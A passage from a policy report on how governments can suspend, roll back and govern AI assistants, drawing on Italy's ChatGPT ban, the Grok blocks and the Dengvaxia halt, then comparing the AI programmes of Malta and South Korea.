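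The sudden ban let economists compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a first version of this research, used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a new release of their software. After that, the difference disappeared. But on a normal day only 2.4% of these users published a release, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

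Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and reports almost the opposite for some programmers. In the first two working days after the ban began, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

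So even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and the headline figure of 50% should not be used to estimate what a shutdown would do. The ban in all these studies also left people with alternatives and possible ways round it. Programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy, as did the use of Tor, which hides where a user is. If many people got round the ban, the studies would underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

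A shutdown today could do more damage, because assistants are far more capable and more people depend on them. It might also be harder to get round, since a VPN can restore someone's access to ChatGPT but can't reconnect a ministry's assistant to the benefits system.

#### The conditions for return

Italy's order was temporary and could be lifted. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that within a week OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the regulator to withdraw the order. The regulator then published a list of conditions, most due by 30 April, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023).

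OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data before they signed up. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their conversations, and had to rely on their consent or on its legitimate interests. It had to let people object to the use of their data. It also had to let them correct false information that ChatGPT produced about them, or have it erased if correction was impossible. These rights covered non-users too, which matters because a chatbot can make false statements about someone who has never used it.

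The regulator also wanted users to declare that they were adults, and it wanted a proper system for checking ages in place by 30 September. OpenAI had until 15 May to begin an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The regulator lifted the ban on 28 April after the company made several changes, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

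The two later deadlines fell after ChatGPT's return, when the regulator had less leverage. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had neither run the campaign it was ordered to run nor provided systems to verify users' ages (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026), so the ruling leaves it unclear whether OpenAI did what it had promised.

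A ministry that pauses its own assistant should publish a similar list, so that the supplier knows what to fix. But it should require the important changes before the assistant returns. If one has to wait, the ministry could keep the relevant feature off until the supplier makes the change.

### The Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. People had been using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's regulator had already sent xAI notices, but found that in its replies the company relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the company added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February.

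The harm came from one feature, image editing. xAI could have switched that feature off and left the rest running. A foreign government has no such control, so both countries had to block the whole service, even for people who used Grok only for other tasks, such as translating letters.

Somebody else had uploaded the photographs of most of the victims, who were not really users of Grok themselves. The blocks may have prevented new images, but they couldn't remove copies that people had already saved or shared, and people could use a VPN to get round them. A woman in one of these pictures needed somebody to find the copies and have them taken down, which is much slower than blocking a website.

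These blocks were also relatively easy to impose, because neither government had put Grok into its public services and other assistants were available. A ministry that blocks its own supplier may cut off its own claimants. It needs a contract that lets it switch off single features, because a law that lets it block a website doesn't give it that power.

### The Philippine dengue vaccine

Stopping a programme sometimes leaves most of the problem in place. In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine. In late November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The government halted the programme within days, but about 830,000 children had already received the vaccine.

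A second dengue infection is often more severe than the first, and the vaccine seems to act like a first infection. It protected children who had already had dengue, but it could make the first real infection more like a second in children who hadn't. Nobody had tested the children's blood before vaccinating them, so parents didn't know which group their child was in.

Sridhar and colleagues later reanalysed the company's trials. Among participants aged 9 to 16 who had never had dengue, 1.57% of those vaccinated were hospitalised with it over five years, compared with 1.09% of those not vaccinated. Among those who had already had dengue, the figures were 0.38% and 1.88%. If a tenth of the 830,000 Filipino children had never had dengue, the vaccine would at these rates cause about 400 extra hospital admissions among them and prevent about 11,000 among the rest.

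So the vaccine may well have helped far more children than it hurt. That did little to reassure parents, who had agreed to a school vaccination without hearing that it might be dangerous for some children. Trust in other vaccines also fell sharply. Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. Measles spread widely soon afterwards, though childhood vaccination rates had been falling before the scare.

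The government could stop giving doses, but it couldn't undo those already given. It could still find the vaccinated children, tell their parents to seek help early if a child had a fever, and pay for treatment. Sanofi refunded the unused doses but refused to refund the used ones. The Philippine Congress later put the refunded money towards medical help for the vaccinated children.

Bad advice from an assistant usually does less damage than a vaccine that worsens a disease, and people can often correct it. But some effects are just as hard to reverse, such as an eviction, or a year in which a pupil let the assistant do all her maths. The daily record of which version each user had would help the ministry find the people affected later. If the ministry hides a known uncertainty at launch, residents may also stop trusting its phone line and letters.

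### What to prepare before launch

The written thresholds decide when a rollback starts. Whether it works depends on what the ministry has arranged by then.

#### An earlier version that still runs

The ministry needs the supplier to keep a fixed copy of the last good version ready for use. A product name isn't enough, because the model behind it can change. OpenAI's API, which lets other organisations' software use its models, offered whichever version of GPT-4o was newest under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, until OpenAI withdrew it on 17 February 2026. Wu points out that the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. An organisation that had built its service around the 2025 version could still get a model called GPT-4o, but not the version it had tested.

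Old versions can be withdrawn within months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. Large organisations can turn on some older models, but only for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. If a disability claim takes 12 weeks to decide, the ministry may discover a fault in the advice shortly before the previous version is withdrawn. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for keeping that version available.

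Switching back to an earlier version can replace one problem with another, because that version may lack a recent security fix or give last year's benefit amounts or deadlines. The ministry should keep the current rules in a separate database that every version reads, and run its safety tests on the old version whenever the rules change.

#### A fallback service

If no version is safe, people need another way to get help. Suppose the assistant has 300,000 users and 5% of them, or 15,000 people, need help with a benefit on any given day. If one adviser can handle 40 calls a day, the phone line would need 375 extra advisers, and few ministries have that many available.

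If the ministry automatically extends every deadline that falls during the shutdown, perhaps only a tenth of these people will need help that day, and 38 extra advisers would be enough. It could train staff from other offices to step in for a week. It could also keep a simple search page for its published guidance, which couldn't fill in forms but would avoid the risk of made-up deadlines. People who can't use a website should go to the front of the phone queue.

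The ministry also has to maintain the fallback while the assistant is working normally. A paper form that nobody has used for two years may require documents that no longer exist.

#### A rehearsal

The rehearsed shutoff tests whether someone can stop a feature. The ministry should also rehearse the days after a shutoff. It could choose one town, tell residents in advance, and on an ordinary weekday restore the previous version, cancel the agent's keys and send urgent cases to the phone line. It should measure how long people wait, how many tasks the agent leaves unfinished, and whether the old version can read memories saved by the newer one.

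The repair team needs practice. Someone could put 100 invented errors among the records of fictitious claimants and see how many the team finds in two days. If it finds only 60, the logs are probably incomplete, and it's much better to learn this before any real claimant is involved. The ministry should repeat the exercise after every major change to the assistant, because a new feature can cause a new kind of damage.

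#### Notice to users

A routine retirement should come with months of notice. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts about the shutdown of an AI agent in China, points out that the period after an announcement gives users time to save information and plan a move elsewhere. But the evidence for notice is weaker than one might expect. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss, but in their own data poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Practical help seemed to matter more. A notice should therefore remind users how to download their conversations, and users should be able to use both versions for a time where that is safe.

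*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) recommends gradually reducing access, where possible, to assistants that people use for their mental health. It also suggests a proper ending, in which the assistant helps the user plan how to cope, and extra support for people at high risk. These proposals are based on how therapists end treatment, and nobody has yet shown how well they work for AI. Finding the people at high risk would mean searching private conversations. A ministry could avoid that by showing every user how to reach a human counsellor.

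In an emergency, the ministry should switch the assistant off first and explain why within hours. It should use text messages, letters and local radio as well as the app, since people may have stopped opening an app that doesn't work. The message has to be specific enough to tell Marek what to do, such as "Between 3 and 7 June the assistant gave the wrong deadline for the heating allowance, and we will accept late claims until 31 July", rather than "We have improved the assistant".

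#### Remedies for harm

The ministry should first correct the record, then restore whatever the person lost, and pay compensation for what it can't restore. It could accept late claims from everyone who asked about the benefit while the fault lasted, without making them prove that they relied on the answer. Claimants would still have to qualify, so this would cost little beyond what they were already owed.

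Some losses need an individual decision. If a tenant was evicted because her rent support came late, an independent panel should decide what the ministry owes her, and award her part of it quickly while it considers the rest. The ministry should pay first and then recover the money from the supplier, so that claimants don't have to wait while the two organisations argue over whether the model or the ministry's database caused the error.

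Non-users need the same remedies as users. If the assistant cancelled the wrong person's appointment, that person needs a new one even though he has no account and received no notice.

#### Contract rights over a foreign supplier

If the model runs on a foreign company's computers, the ministry can't restore an earlier version by itself. The contract should let the ministry or the regulator order a return to a named version within, say, four hours, without first proving a fault. It should also require the supplier to give a year's notice before retiring a version the programme uses, and to help with repairs. The ministry should keep its own copy of the action log. It should also control access to its booking and benefits systems, so that it can stop an agent even if it can't reach the company.

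The company will object that running old models for one customer is expensive, and it is, because each version takes up computing capacity that could serve other people. The ministry should know the price before it signs. It can then pay for this as it would for insurance, or accept a shorter period in return for a better fallback.

Suing a company abroad can take years, so the ministry should hold back part of each payment, or require a bank guarantee, to cover compensation. A refund for the unused months of a subscription would have the same weakness as the Dengvaxia refund, because it would pay nothing to people harmed while the assistant was in use.

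Even a good contract won't help if the company goes bankrupt or its own government orders it to stop serving the country. The ministry could ask for a copy of the model to keep for emergencies, but few companies would agree, and running it would require expensive computers and skilled staff. A more realistic backup is a smaller model released for anyone to run. It would probably give worse answers, so the ministry might limit it to explaining forms and finding the right office. But the ministry could run it on computers inside the country, where no foreign supplier could switch it off.

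## Judging two national programmes: Malta and South Korea

Malta gives residents a year's subscription to an American company's AI assistant, while South Korea is helping its own companies build free assistants, mostly on Korean models. Both governments call their programme AI for All.

By early December 2026, Malta's programme had run for about half a year, so it can be judged partly on what it has done. South Korea's had not yet opened to the public and can be judged mostly on what has been announced. Either government may also have safeguards it hasn't made public, so the lack of a published document doesn't prove that a safeguard doesn't exist.

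### Malta's course and subscription

Malta's programme, AI għal Kulħadd, is open to residents aged 14 and over. According to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026), participants take three courses, on the fundamentals of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning, and answer the assessments. Those who complete all three get a certificate and a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal. In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and started, and 15,839 finished.

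By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000, about 6% of Malta's population, had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. People finished at a rate of more than 2,200 a week in the first seven weeks, but fewer than 1,000 a week after that. The keenest people probably came first, as usually happens with a voluntary offer, so what the ministry learns from them may not apply to everyone else.

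These figures don't show how many people use their subscription, or whether the courses made anyone better at spotting a wrong answer. The 18,000 or so applicants who hadn't finished the courses may be the more interesting group. Some were presumably still working through them, but others may have given up because the material was too hard or they had no time. The ministry could easily ask them why they hadn't finished.

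The government will not publish its agreement with OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to put a copy before parliament. In an answer published on 3 November, Schembri refused, saying it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, but he offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. According to Illum, the answer gave no details of the agreement's value, its commercial conditions or what each side has to do.

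Commercial secrecy might justify hiding a discount, but it's a poor reason to hide what OpenAI may do with residents' conversations or what happens when the free year ends. The ministry could publish those clauses and black out the rest. The confidential reading is better than nothing, because Carabott might notice a bad clause, but he couldn't tell voters what it was.

Residents can still read OpenAI's ordinary terms, but they can't learn from them whether Malta negotiated anything better. The most urgent question is what happens when the free year ends, because the first subscriptions should start running out in early summer 2027. If they renew automatically at the full price, as OpenAI's free year in India did, thousands of people could start paying without having decided to.

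### Whether the course works as consent or as a stage

The course has one clear advantage over an "I agree" button because people have to answer questions, which gives the ministry some evidence that they understood something. A person who has just learned that chatbots make mistakes is better able to decide whether to use one.

But informed consent has to be about a particular use of a particular product. Someone could answer every question about AI correctly and still not know who can read her conversations, or whether OpenAI will train a model on them. The course also can't explain an agreement that the government keeps secret. Because the subscription is a reward for finishing, some people will rush through the questions to get it, much as they would skip a page of terms.

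Malta does better on the freedom to refuse. The government hasn't announced that any public service depends on the subscription, so a resident who ignores the offer apparently loses only the free year. It is less clear what protects 14-year-olds, who can join but would normally need a parent's permission as well as their own agreement.

The course doesn't work as a rollout stage either, because it assesses applicants instead of testing the programme before more people join. If the first 15,839 subscribers had run into serious problems, nothing in the published design would have stopped the next 16,000 from getting the same subscription. The course does slow the intake and record when each person joined. The ministry could have made a proper comparison possible by randomly assigning applicants to start in June or September.

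So the course is useful preparation for consent, but it is neither consent nor a stage.

### South Korea's three assistants

On 13 July 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced a chatbot that anyone in the country could use free and without limits, as Koh reports in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (2026). The programme is for all 51 million residents, according to Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. In August the ministry chose three groups of companies to provide the chatbot. The mobile operators SK Telecom and KT each lead one, and Kakao, which runs the messenger KakaoTalk, leads the third.

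*전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) describes the quite different services that the three groups plan. People will be able to phone or text SK Telecom's assistant without installing an app, which should help older people. The company is also working on enabling the assistant to issue 83 kinds of official certificate. KT is putting its assistant into a search portal, shopping and property sites, and television. Kakao wants people to search, book, pay and apply for public services inside a KakaoTalk conversation, and it plans a marketplace where outside developers can offer their own agents.

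South Korea has announced more of its terms than Malta has. Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that at least half of the models in each service must be Korean models trained independently by their developers, and at least 30% of the service's model use must go to Korean models from other companies. The government planned to give each operator 256 Nvidia B200 chips. Bahk (2026) adds in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* that companies must keep essential functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out, but can charge for premium features.

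That is a better promise than anyone got from Free Basics or the Indian subscriptions, but it covers price, not quality. Nam estimates that 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each person asked four short questions and the model had 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). SK Telecom's A.X K1 has about 500 billion, so the same chips would serve far fewer people. A company that runs short of money could keep its promise while moving free users to a smaller, worse model or deciding that a useful function isn't essential.

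AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that on 1 December President Lee Jae-myung questioned whether the service should be free in the ordinary sense. He suggested that users could instead receive a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. Paying people for their data could be fair if they can refuse and still use the assistant. But the payment would be most tempting to people who are short of money, and a company can't easily remove their conversations from a model it has already trained. It's worrying that such a basic term was still undecided two weeks before the planned launch.

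A new rule will let developers use identifiable personal data to build AI from March 2027, about three months after the assistants are due to open. The privacy commission published a draft decree to go with it on 23 November. *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (박, 2026) reports that developers would first have to assess the risks of any technology that seriously threatens privacy, and strictly control access to the data. If the rule allows new uses of people's conversations, the companies should ask users for consent again.

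### A closed beta and a fixed launch date

South Korea tested the services on a limited group first, in a closed beta (a trial release by invitation) that began on 16 October, as 유 reports in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (2026). The first users were mainly staff of the participating companies and of public bodies. The companies wanted to check the services' stability and user experience. Government officials planned their own first inspection, also closed to the public, for 16 October.

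This was a sensible first stage for finding crashes and broken links. It was much less suitable for finding out what happens when an 80-year-old phones the assistant about her pension, because employees of technology companies are unlikely to ask the same questions or be misled by the same answers. A beta with 3,000 people would also probably miss a fault that affects one user in 10,000. Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026) reports that Kakao alone was aiming for 5 million monthly users by December, and at that size the same fault would affect about 500 people.

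The schedule left little time to act on what the beta found. In July the ministry had planned to start the beta in September, only about a month after choosing the companies. The beta started in mid-October instead, but the launch stayed in December. The head of Daum, the search portal in KT's group, said the companies had been working with very little time, according to *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026).

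An SK Telecom manager said foreign companies were moving so fast that SK Telecom would release the service quickly and improve it by watching how customers reacted, instead of spending a long time perfecting it (김, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*). The same article notes that functions that act for users were still in development. Releasing early and improving later is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, where a disappointed customer soon complains, but it works badly for benefit claims, since someone who gets the wrong deadline in December may not find out until spring.

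On 2 December the ministry confirmed that all three services would open on 15 December, and the companies were making their final checks (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). The launch would take the programme from a closed beta to the whole country in one step. By contrast, the Government Digital Service opened GOV.UK Chat to one app's users before it advertised the chatbot.

The planned order of functions is more cautious than the order of users. 최 and 윤 report that the services will start mainly as general chatbots, and that specialised agents, such as one that books train tickets, will follow in 2027. That order is sensible because a bad answer usually does less damage than a bad action. But the science minister told the cabinet on 1 December that the services would include agent functions connected to government systems, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services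 developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Both accounts could be right if the agents launched in December do only a few simple things, like issuing a certificate. The ministry should publish a list of what these agents can do, because their functions determine how much can go wrong on the first day.

### What was still unsettled in November

#### Access to government data

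An assistant can't do much for a benefit claimant unless it can reach the government's records. *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시* (이, 2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no common standard for how much access a private company's assistant could have to public databases and administrative systems. Public bodies said they couldn't give private companies blanket access to administrative or personal information. The government planned to use the results of the beta to decide on access before the launch.

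The public bodies' caution is right, even if it makes the first version less useful. The same article reports a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, in which 68.5% wanted the assistant to find information and answer questions, and 38.6% wanted help with government support and public services. So a chatbot with no access to anyone's records could still do what most people want. The survey left out older people, who may need more help with applications.

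#### Liability for errors

In November, nobody had settled where Marek, the pensioner from the earlier examples, should complain if the assistant filed the wrong application for him, or whether the company or the government office would be responsible. Park Tae-woong, who chairs a panel of South Korea's national AI strategy committee, argued that the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first if an agent makes a transaction outside the user's explicit instructions. He said no such arrangement existed yet (안, *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*, 2026).

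Park particularly objected to companies escaping responsibility on the grounds that the user had pressed a confirmation button. He has a good point, because a confirmation helps when the user can see the mistake, such as a wrong date on a train ticket, but not when the form looks correct and is for the wrong benefit.

Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI agents. The most common concern, shared by eight of them, was uncertainty about how the rules assign roles and responsibility. Seven were unsure how much of a user's authority they could hand to an agent. Most already required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data and other actions with serious effects, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*. The privacy commission planned to use the results in a guide due at the end of 2026, which may be after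 the assistants are released.

A state research institute, KISDI, is writing a separate guide on protecting people who use agents. The draft covers how to change an agent's permissions, how to stop it, and how to complain and get redress. In November, the researcher presenting the draft said the guide probably wouldn't be ready that year.

#### A place to report harm

South Korea's AI Safety Institute plans a public portal where people can report dangerous behaviour by AI, but it will open in early 2027 at the earliest. The institute's director described the portal in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Reports would be most useful in the first weeks after the assistants launch, because millions of people may be trying them for the first time. The companies will presumably take complaints, but someone harmed by another person's agent may not know which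 company to contact.

On 12 November the institute and the science ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and risks. The institute checks the reports and passes them on to the companies. The volunteers can find many obvious faults, but 80 people can't represent a country of 51 million.

### Who could stop the launch

The director also said that the AI Safety Institute assesses risks but doesn't approve or halt releases. Companies and the government then decide whether to launch or restrict a product. The institute needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and the director said that companies don't invite it in just because it wants to evaluate them.

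The institute has assessed models from the government's project to develop Korean foundation models, and it took part in an assessment before Kakao used AI. Some of that work may cover models used in the new assistants. But testing a model doesn't show what happens when it can phone people, remember their habits and reach government systems. The institute's director thinks evaluators should watch agents complete whole tasks in a simulated environment and test Korean models in Korean, since safety results can differ between languages.

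The science ministry has power over the programme, but it also chose the companies, set the launch date and promotes the result. NIPA, the agency discussing privacy and safety measures with the three groups, is a body for promoting the technology industry. Its officials may do the work very well, but they would still find it awkward to tell their minister to postpone a launch he had just announced to the cabinet.

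The ministry's budget plans for 2027 show a similar priority, with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). It is reasonable for the safety budget to be smaller, since computer chips cost far more than evaluators. But the institute's director says that testing agents takes more and more computing power, which makes such a small safety budget harder to defend.

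The privacy commission has a procedure that comes closer to independent review. A company can ask it to check a new service's plans before launch, and avoids penalties if it then carries out the measures they agreed. In 2026 the commission checked six such services, including by site visit, and found that all six had carried out the agreed measures. One had also shortened the period for which it would keep important personal data by at least 75%, as 박 reports in *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검* (2026). The six did not include AI for All, but the commission was checking only services that had already launched. It may have reviewed the new assistants separately. The review covers only privacy, though, so it wouldn't catch wrong answers about benefits.

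#### Consent that lasts

The privacy commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said in September that protecting privacy in the age of agents must not stop at a user's one-time consent, and that organisations should keep checking that an agent uses its powers properly and be able to prove it. This report takes that to mean people should be able to see what they have allowed an assistant to do and which of their records it has used.

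Song was talking about agents in general, but the principle fits these services. The government says the services will detect users' locations. KT plans to remember people's conversations, interests and habits from the first day so it can send reminders, and SK Telecom wants to use health records. A person should be able to accept reminders about a vehicle inspection without letting the same company see her health records.

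#### People who never use the assistants

The safety institute's director warned that people who don't use AI can be harmed by tasks that others give it. His example was the national university entrance exam, where honest candidates lose places if others secretly get answers from AI. He wants a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants agents to keep records so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

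Human approval protects the user more than anyone else. SK Telecom is developing an agent that phones restaurants from the user's number, asks about tables, parking or pets, and makes a booking. It tells the restaurant owner that it is an AI agent acting for a customer, as it should. But if a million people used it, one in 100 wanted a table on a given evening, and the agent tried three restaurants for each, restaurants would get 30,000 calls, even though each customer had approved a harmless request. The company also plans for its agent to phone government offices, where the extra calls could make people who phone for themselves wait longer.

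### The governments' case

Both governments have good reasons for their programmes. Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, calls access to AI a "basic right" because AI will increasingly affect people's education, work and income. Nam cites government figures showing that about 23 million South Koreans already use generative AI, which leaves around 28 million who don't. A service that works by ordinary phone call could reach some of them. Malta's offer is less equal in practice, since people have to complete three courses first, and those who find computers difficult are probably the least likely to finish.

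Malta has the better case on skills. Its minister says the courses give people the knowledge to use AI safely, and it seems sensible to teach people about an assistant's mistakes before giving them access to it. South Korea's companies are trying to make their assistants so familiar that people need no training. Familiarity makes an assistant easier to start using, but it doesn't teach people when to doubt an answer.

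South Korea's other main argument is independence. Koh mentions the fear that foreign companies could raise prices or withdraw their services, and President Lee wants Koreans' data under Korean control. The first worry is well founded, given how quickly companies have ended free offers and retired models. The South Korean government can also enforce an order against a company in Seoul more easily than against one in San Francisco. But keeping data in the country doesn't determine who may read it, and a Korean company could misuse a conversation about someone's marriage as easily as an American company could.

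Malta could hardly build a competitive model by itself, so buying from abroad makes sense. Offering a choice between OpenAI and Microsoft also makes the country a little less dependent on one supplier. But that choice can't make up for keeping the OpenAI agreement secret, because a small country that relies on a large foreign company depends heavily on the terms of its contract.

None of these arguments is a reason to launch on a particular day. South Koreans can already use free versions of foreign chatbots, and the science minister says the new service's technology is almost 90% as good as that of some foreign companies' paid versions. A month's delay would therefore do most people little harm. It would do more harm to those who can only manage a phone call, which is a reason to test that service carefully with them first.

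### The two programmes side by side

In the table, "none found" means that no public document on the point came to light. The ministries or companies may still have one.

| Point | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Independent review: none found. An opposition MP has questioned the minister in parliament. | The ministry in charge arranged its own inspection. The AI Safety Institute can't approve or stop a release. Published review of the three services: none found. |
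| Terms | The subscription is free for a year. The government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI. Rules for renewal: none found. | Essential functions must stay free, and the ministry has announced its conditions on Korean models. Full contracts and rules on using conversations: none found. |
| Consent | People apply voluntarily and pass assessments on AI in general. Separate consent for uses of data, and rules for under-18s: none found. | The privacy commissioner says one-time consent is not enough. Consent screens for the three services: none found before launch. |
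| Stages | Everyone aged 14 and over can apply, and the course slows the intake. Gates: none found. | A closed beta comes first, then a national launch, then more agents in 2027. Pass marks: none found. |
| Stop rules | None found. | None found. A public portal for reporting harm is due in early 2027 at the earliest. |
| Rollback | None found. | None found. An unfinished guide covers how users can stop an agent. |

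The last two rows look almost the same, but the gaps matter more in South Korea. Malta is giving people products they could already buy, and it hasn't announced any connection to residents' public records. If ChatGPT fails for a week, a Maltese resident can still claim her pension in the usual way. South Korea plans to let assistants apply for services and make payments, and some of the people it most wants to reach will have little experience checking what software tells them.

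South Korea's design would also make a rollback more complicated. KT plans to save computing power by sending each request to whichever of several Korean models suits it best, so two people who ask about the same benefit on the same morning could get answers from different models. To find out who received a faulty answer, KT would need to record which model produced each reply. For a simpler assistant, a daily record of which version each person had would be enough.

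The weakest part of Malta's programme is its terms, and Malta could quickly fix most of the problem by publishing the clauses on data and renewal. It has until the first subscriptions expire in 2027 to tell people what will happen to their accounts.

Anyone who signs up for South Korea's programme on 15 December will be able to find out some of what is missing from the table, such as which permissions the assistants ask for and whether people can refuse them one at a time. But users won't be able to see how many wrong answers would make the ministry switch a service off. The ministry would have to publish that number, preferably before the first agents start filing applications.
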